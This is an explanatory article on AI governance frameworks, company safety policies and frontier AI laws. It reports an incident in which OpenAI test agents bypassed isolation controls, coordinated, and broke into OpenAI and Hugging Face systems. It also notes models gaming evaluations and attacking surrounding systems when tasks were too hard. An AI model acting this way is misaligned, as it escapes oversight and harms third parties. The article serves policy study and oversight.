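# Governance frameworks for the safety of transformative AI, and what universities and other institutions can contribute

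## What is a governance framework for transformative AI?

A governance framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules, duties and institutions for steering how people develop and use it. Transformative AI means AI that would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because this describes a possible future more than any particular product, the frameworks mostly cover what might lead to it, which is the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the companies that train them. Some frameworks are policies that companies write for themselves, others are national laws or draft laws, and a few are proposed agreements between states. They differ on which dangers matter most and how much a company should have to prove before it goes ahead.

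### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' cybersecurity skills. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI kept for internal research, and the models in the tests had reduced safeguards.

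OpenAI defines the incident as the events of 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the outside inquiry, OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July, and a technical report followed on 26 August.

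All this happened during a test. A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would not have applied to the main model involved, because OpenAI had not released it.

### Transformative AI and frontier models

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from a funder. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained what the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) meant by the term: AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He conceded that this leaves a great deal to judgment and added a more concrete test, which a system can pass in any of three ways:

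- It could do, unaided, all the work of the human scientists who develop some technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

An AI system could transform the world without resembling a human mind. It could be extremely good in a few fields and hopeless at the rest, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

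People still contest the label, partly because of the size of the change it describes. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser found that most people who encounter the definition misread it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" has accustomed them to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and on these the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death or the two world wars. He also acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's forecast, a reasonable chance of a change that large within a few decades, was very contentious.

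In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) thought existing definitions were too ambiguous to be very useful and proposed three levels. All three involve change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI would cause such change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. Transformative AI would cause it across most of life, as electricity did. They reserve "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which is what Karnofsky originally meant by "transformative". Two people can therefore agree that transformative AI is coming while one expects change comparable to electricity and the other expects change comparable to the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone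 also thought that wider use of the surveillance technology available at the time might be enough to reach the lowest level, without any further breakthrough.

Other definitions are economic. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defined it as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of definitions, includes one that requires the world economy's growth to accelerate tenfold. AI could presumably take over half of all work without accelerating growth nearly that much, so it may well meet one definition but not the other.

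The term "transformative AI" is vague, but timing is a worse problem for lawmakers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that observers may be able to tell that a system was transformative only after it has spread through the economy. Legal duties have to start earlier, so they must depend on something an official can check in advance. The term can describe the concern, but it is poorly suited to determining when an obligation applies.

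"Frontier model" is the usual substitute. It means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes three ways to define the term precisely. The first uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Compute is easy to count but measures a model's abilities only indirectly, and thresholds vary widely. One definition in the institute's review uses 10^26 operations and another uses 2 × 10^24, a fiftyfold difference. The second compares a model with the best existing ones. This threshold rises as the field advances, so a dangerous model drops out of the category once better ones appear. The third names the dangerous abilities directly, such as helping to design chemical weapons or evading human control. This comes closest to what people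 care about, but it requires tests that can detect those abilities beforehand, and how to build such tests remains an open question.

### What the frameworks are for

Three dangers come up often. One is catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to cause harm on a very large scale, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts that biological misuse is requiring less expertise as AI gets better at tasks such as pathogen design.

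Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot correct or stop them. The July incident somewhat resembles this on a small scale, since the agents did things that OpenAI had built controls to prevent.

Concentrated power means that a small group uses AI to gain unprecedented, long-lasting control over everyone else. It seems to get less attention than the other two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by independent experts from many countries, has sections on biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none under the name "concentrated power".

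### Why governing it is hard

Developers know more about their models than regulators do. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports, citing the company's technical report of late August, that the behaviour behind the July break-in at Hugging Face emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A duty to report what a company knows achieves little if nobody inside the company has connected such signs.

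Governments can try to close the gap by hiring people who understand the technology. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), agrees that good regulation needs deep technical and legal expertise. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which incumbent companies shape the rules to their advantage. Capture becomes easier the more a regulator depends on those companies for its understanding of the technology.

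Competition discourages caution, because a company that spends three extra months on testing gives its rivals three months to advance. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the scientific assessment of the same name, describes this as a trade-off between speed to market and thorough testing. It adds that models can game evaluations, which makes the results less reliable and so presumably weakens the case for paying for more of them. Companies also have a reason to be careful, because they lose reputation if their systems do harm. But they lose it only when something goes visibly wrong, whereas delay costs money every time. The obvious remedy is a rule that binds all the rivals, but a national law can bind only those within its jurisdiction.

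Companies also release new AI capabilities faster than policymakers can react, according to *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025). AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge, a problem the scientific assessment calls the "evidence dilemma" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2026). Governments may act too late if they wait for proof, but may write the wrong rules into law if they act early.

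Export controls on computers show how a technical threshold can become outdated. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The controls failed to keep computing power from American adversaries and may have hurt American industry. A rule's wording can also fail when the technology has changed little. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. Any AI rule that relies on a number of training operations could fail in either way.

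### The forms a framework can take

A principle states a value or an aim, such as fairness or human oversight, and leaves people to work out what it requires. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a named company to do particular things. In October 2023, for example, OpenAI published its approach to frontier AI risks after the British government asked developers for commitments, as Narayanan and colleagues recount.

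A technical standard describes how to do something, such as run a safety test or label AI-generated content, precisely enough that different companies can do it the same way. Standards are usually voluntary, but a contract or law can make them compulsory.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that courts or a regulator can enforce. Licensing and auditing schemes normally need one because somebody must have the authority to refuse a licence or demand documents. A treaty binds states, which must then impose its requirements on their own companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals of this kind and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty.

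These forms run roughly from weak to strong in enforcement, but a vague statute can demand less of a company than a precise promise does. The forms also overlap. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a week in June 2026 in which the White House issued an executive order on AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and two members of Congress from different parties had a draft Great American AI Act in circulation. OpenAI's document was a company's proposal for binding law that would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. A reader can learn very little from its form alone about what a developer would have to do differently.

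### Five questions for any framework

Five questions bring that out, whatever the form:

1. Whom does it bind? The answer may be one company, all developers above a certain size, the users of a model, or states.
2. What triggers a duty? Possible triggers include an amount of training compute, a dangerous result in a test, the release of a model, and an accident.
3. What must the developer show? A company might have to publish a policy, report test results, or make a full argument that its system is safe enough.
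4. Who checks? This could be the developer's own staff, an outside evaluator whom the developer picks and pays, or a public body with powers of its own.
5. What follows a breach? The range runs from bad publicity through fines to an order to stop.

Similar schemes already exist. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance* sorted the research field into problems, options and proposals. Narayanan and colleagues at CSET asked three questions about five American proposals: which risks matter and who should have primary oversight, who receives tasks and is able to carry them out, and whether the proposed tools would achieve the aim. To identify each proposal's assumptions, they first broke it down into why, what, who and how to govern. They left out when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed it. The question about triggers covers part of that omission, and the question about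 breaches distinguishes binding duties from voluntary aims.

Two of the proposals in the CSET study would have developers test their models and watch for risks, but they differ over who checks that developers do so. In its 2023 approach, OpenAI assigned nearly every area of governance to its own teams, in one case together with a joint board with Microsoft, and brought in outsiders mainly to test models. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which three American civil society organisations published the same year, assigned the work to Congress, federal agencies and independent auditors with full access to data, and required companies to demonstrate their compliance.

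The same questions apply to the July 2026 incident. OpenAI trained the main model and ran the tests, and Hugging Face suffered the break-in, so a framework might bind OpenAI as a maker of models, as an operator of dangerous experiments, or not at all. The duty might have begun when OpenAI trained the model, when it reduced the safeguards for the tests, when the behaviour first appeared in May, or only when the agents got out. Did OpenAI owe anyone evidence beforehand that its isolation would hold, and how strong did that evidence have to be? According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour afterwards, at OpenAI's request and only for the week that OpenAI specified. That leaves open who should have been checking in May. If OpenAI breached a duty,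 the consequence could be a fine, a halt to such tests, compensation for Hugging Face, or only embarrassment. California's lawsuit over the incident may have some bearing on this.

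## What have AI companies promised to do?

Most leading AI developers have a written policy on dangerous models, usually called a frontier safety framework. OpenAI already had one when its agents broke into Hugging Face. In its framework, a developer publishes a list of the dangerous capabilities it tests for and explains what it will do when it finds them. Each company chooses which capabilities to list and how to respond to them.

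### How a framework works

A developer with a framework commits in advance to certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of preparation to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, whereas a fire escape only limits the losses.

The developer starts by naming a risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most of the twelve companies they studied monitor two to four risks, usually chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A few companies also describe how the harm would happen. Meta, for instance, sets out a scenario in which a model automates an entire break-in at a well-defended company, then lists the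 abilities the model would need.

The next part is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. One of OpenAI's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it makes possible a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. Few thresholds are this precise. Many companies refer only to "meaningful uplift" to an attacker, without defining how much uplift is meaningful.

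The developer then tests the model. Testers have to try hard to get the model's best performance, because a determined attacker would, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. They also have to repeat the tests, since better tools and further training can make an existing model more capable. Naver, a South Korean company, promises to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, but most of the twelve do not commit to a regular schedule.

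If a model crosses the threshold, the developer applies the matching safeguards. Security measures prevent outsiders from stealing the model and prevent the model from copying itself to outside computers. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its users, are meant to prevent misuse. For loss of control, the developer needs evidence that the model will not act against its instructions, or could not do much harm if it did. Ideally, the safeguards would also have a measurable target, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to trick the model into helping with misuse, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set one.

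Finally, the developer decides whether to continue. If the safeguards are inadequate, it is supposed to stop training or hold back the release until they improve. How firm that commitment is depends largely on whether the company wrote that it "will" stop or that it "may consider" stopping.

### From Anthropic's first policy to Seoul

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first of these policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped those measures into "AI Safety Levels", which become stricter as models become more dangerous. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework.

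In May 2024 the idea spread to the rest of the industry when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Others joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. They also promised to publish their frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues did their study, twelve companies had done so and six others, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, had not. The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different amounts of risk.

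Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they were among seventeen Chinese companies that signed a domestic set in December 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. These companies pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and repair vulnerabilities promptly. Their pledges seem closer to a general duty of care than to the if-then structure of a frontier safety framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework in July 2025 that does have that structure. Its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

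### Three frameworks compared

The table applies the five questions from the previous section to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in the versions that Stelling and colleagues examined. Anthropic has since replaced its policy with a February 2026 version, which drops the promise that the company would pause even if its competitors did not.

| | Anthropic (version 2.2, May 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
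|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| What triggers a duty? | A capability that calls for a higher AI Safety Level; tests recur at fixed intervals and as training compute grows | "High" or "Critical" ability in a tracked category, such as cybersecurity | A "Critical Capability Level" in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research |
| What must the developer show? | A report on capabilities and another on safeguards, with public summaries | Two similar reports, and published results for major releases | A safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough); no promise to publish test results |
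| Who checks? | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide; the board and an outside trust receive the reports; outsiders review procedure about once a year | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides; a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| What follows a breach? | Staff can report it anonymously; reports about the officer's own conduct can go to the board | The board can order a change of course | Hardly any stated procedure |

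None of the three companies set a penalty that an outside body could impose if it broke its commitments. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but what counts as a violation remains unclear.

The frameworks are precise about different things. Google DeepMind states how well it should protect a model from theft at each capability level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. OpenAI sets no such standard for security, but is clearer than the others about safeguards against misuse. It says they should resist attempts to trick the model, detect harmful activity and restrict some abilities to users OpenAI has vetted.

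### How OpenAI applied its framework to GPT-6 Astra

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, the highest, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI had to apply the Critical level for the first time in the summer of 2026.

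A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

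OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. Under the new monitoring rules, staff are expected to stop an activity if an alert suggests a serious security violation and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

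It is hard to say how much the framework contributed to OpenAI's slowdown. The company gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary results on Astra, and the incident alone might have been enough. Stelling and colleagues read the framework as a commitment to halt further development at the Critical level. OpenAI halted some development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, which is consistent with that commitment only if the controls were good enough. The company also conceded that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which it plans to revise.

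By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unreported flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer's command line when a well-defended browser opened a file.

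OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards made Astra safe enough to release. In tests where users tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The company also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

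These are large improvements, but about one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals. Other safeguards, such as automatic filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts, may well stop most of those. The framework sets no limit on how many can get through before the risk is no longer "sufficiently minimized", so an outsider can disagree with OpenAI's decision but can't show that it broke a rule.

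OpenAI delayed and restricted GPT-6 Astra because it had crossed the highest threshold, but still began releasing it on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing code to demonstrate that an attack works. OpenAI reserved those abilities for a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may interrupt customers' legitimate work, even when it has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

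### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published their study in December 2025. They used risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation as a benchmark to develop 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether a company has defined the maximum harm it will accept from each kind of risk.

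A company scored 0% on a criterion that its framework did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, two others reviewed them, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Any of the companies could have scored 54% by matching the best existing commitment on each criterion.

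The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and auditors for decades, and AI companies could adopt them now. That makes a low score harder to excuse in governance than in risk analysis, where the best practices together would score only 39%, possibly because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks.

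The ranking deserves less weight. The researchers scored what companies wrote, so a company that ignores an impressive document scores higher than a careful company with a sparse one. They also checked only whether a commitment existed, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch anything. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, whereas another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

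### Checks inside the company

High-risk industries often separate the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it, so that commercial pressure has less influence on the assessment. Most of the twelve frameworks include little of this separation. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, but its Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to train and deploy models, so it is unclear whether the officer acts as a check on those decisions or helps make them.

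Internal auditors are employees who examine whether a company's controls work, independently of the managers who run them. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for involving them. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general internal audit. Even Microsoft's auditors may only be checking that staff followed the procedure, and a company can follow its procedure and still release a dangerous model.

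A board risk committee is a group of directors who oversee how management handles risk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review executives' decisions and demand reports from them, and the board can reverse those decisions. Together, these powers form one of the strongest internal checks in the study. The Safety Advisory Group, which sits below the executives, is weaker because OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without its participation. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for this kind of board oversight.

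Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic consults the Trust on changes to the policy and sends it the reports and the decision before deploying a model. No other company in the study had a clear equivalent. These rights do not include a veto, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each model. The Trust's power to elect directors is probably more important, although replacing directors is a slow way to stop a particular release.

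### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

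1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

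The last three would fill some of the widest gaps that Stelling and colleagues found, so the Accord could improve matters considerably if the companies carry it out. However, it sets no capability thresholds and specifies no circumstances in which a company must stop. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" (text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*), but the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

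The Accord is neither a law nor a regulation, so nobody can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and that commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also establishes no common auditor or testing method. The lack of legal force was deliberate. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

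The companies later agreed to some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date, they "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance. The dates make a failure easier to notice, but the Accord sets no penalty for missing them.

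### Should companies govern themselves?

Speed is a good argument for self-governance. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within days of seeing the test results, and no legislature could have written a rule in that time. The company also had the model, the staff who understood it and the computers to test it on, while most regulators have none of these. Voluntary frameworks let companies try different approaches, and lawmakers in Europe and America have since built on the results.

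But a company that can tighten its policy in a week can loosen it just as quickly. Expertise also does not remove a conflict of interest. OpenAI probably understood Astra better than anyone else did, but it also had the most to gain from concluding that Astra was safe enough to sell. Its framework had been in place for more than two years when the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools.

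Another problem is that the frameworks let companies lower their safeguards in response to competition. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to do so if a competitor built an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable provisions. Each is defensible for a single company, since there may be little point in holding back a model when a similar one already exists. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

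The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has replied that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is true, but it is a better argument for giving every developer the same threshold than for letting each choose its own.

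## What do the laws already passed require?

The European Union and three American states now legally require much of what frontier developers were already doing voluntarily. A large developer must assess the worst risks of its models, act on what it finds and report serious incidents to a public authority. It still has a lot of freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable, and none of the main laws in force holds every frontier developer to the same capability threshold.

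### The EU AI Act

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI. According to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, the law bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties because people can use these models for almost anything. These providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

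Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms that concern the Commission: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 gives the provider four further duties:

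- Evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a provider to correct a problem, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act.

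Article 55 is short and leaves unclear how thorough an evaluation must be or how far a provider must reduce a risk. The Commission addresses these questions through a code of practice.

### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is for providers of models with systemic risk, and those that sign it must write a Safety and Security Framework, much like the frontier safety frameworks that companies already had.

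The chapter's requirements are more demanding for internal governance, the area where Stelling and colleagues found the companies furthest behind the best existing practice. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The study focuses on how to divide the responsibilities, which it identifies as the part most in need of clarification.

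About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025), while Meta refused, arguing that it restricts innovation. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signatories can demonstrate compliance through the measures in the Code, while other providers must do so by other means. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. It noted that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies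 to sign. The accusation is overstated, since Meta refused, but the prospect of closer scrutiny and larger fines makes signing less voluntary.

### California's SB 53

California passed its law after a stronger bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models, and set up a working group to study the question. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which builds on the group's report. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch", and legislators removed independent audits from it before it passed, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

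GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

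A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the dangers of using its models internally. It must also comply with that framework, which is the main difference from the voluntary system. But the law sets no minimum standard for the commitments in the framework, and a company may weaken them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty to comply also gives companies some reason to write vaguely, because vague commitments are harder to break.

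When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. This duty also covers unreleased models, such as the main one in the Hugging Face break-in.

The incident reports are less useful than they sound. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

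- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

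A break-in that injures nobody could probably qualify only under the last of these. In a case like Hugging Face's, the duty to report could depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely got past its controls. The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, because it was testing cybersecurity skills, not deception.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Covered employees are only those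 whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train an equally powerful model and would have to report incidents, but it could not be fined under this clause for failing to report them.

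### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, has the same thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same framework and definitions.

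New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The law has no whistleblower section. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

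New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the system. The office can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could fix some gaps without waiting for the legislature. That power may eventually matter more than the shorter deadline.

Illinois passed the third of these laws, SB 315, in 2026, becoming the first state to require outside audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure statements and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. The reporting deadlines and maximum penalties match New York's, and the whistleblower rules resemble California's.

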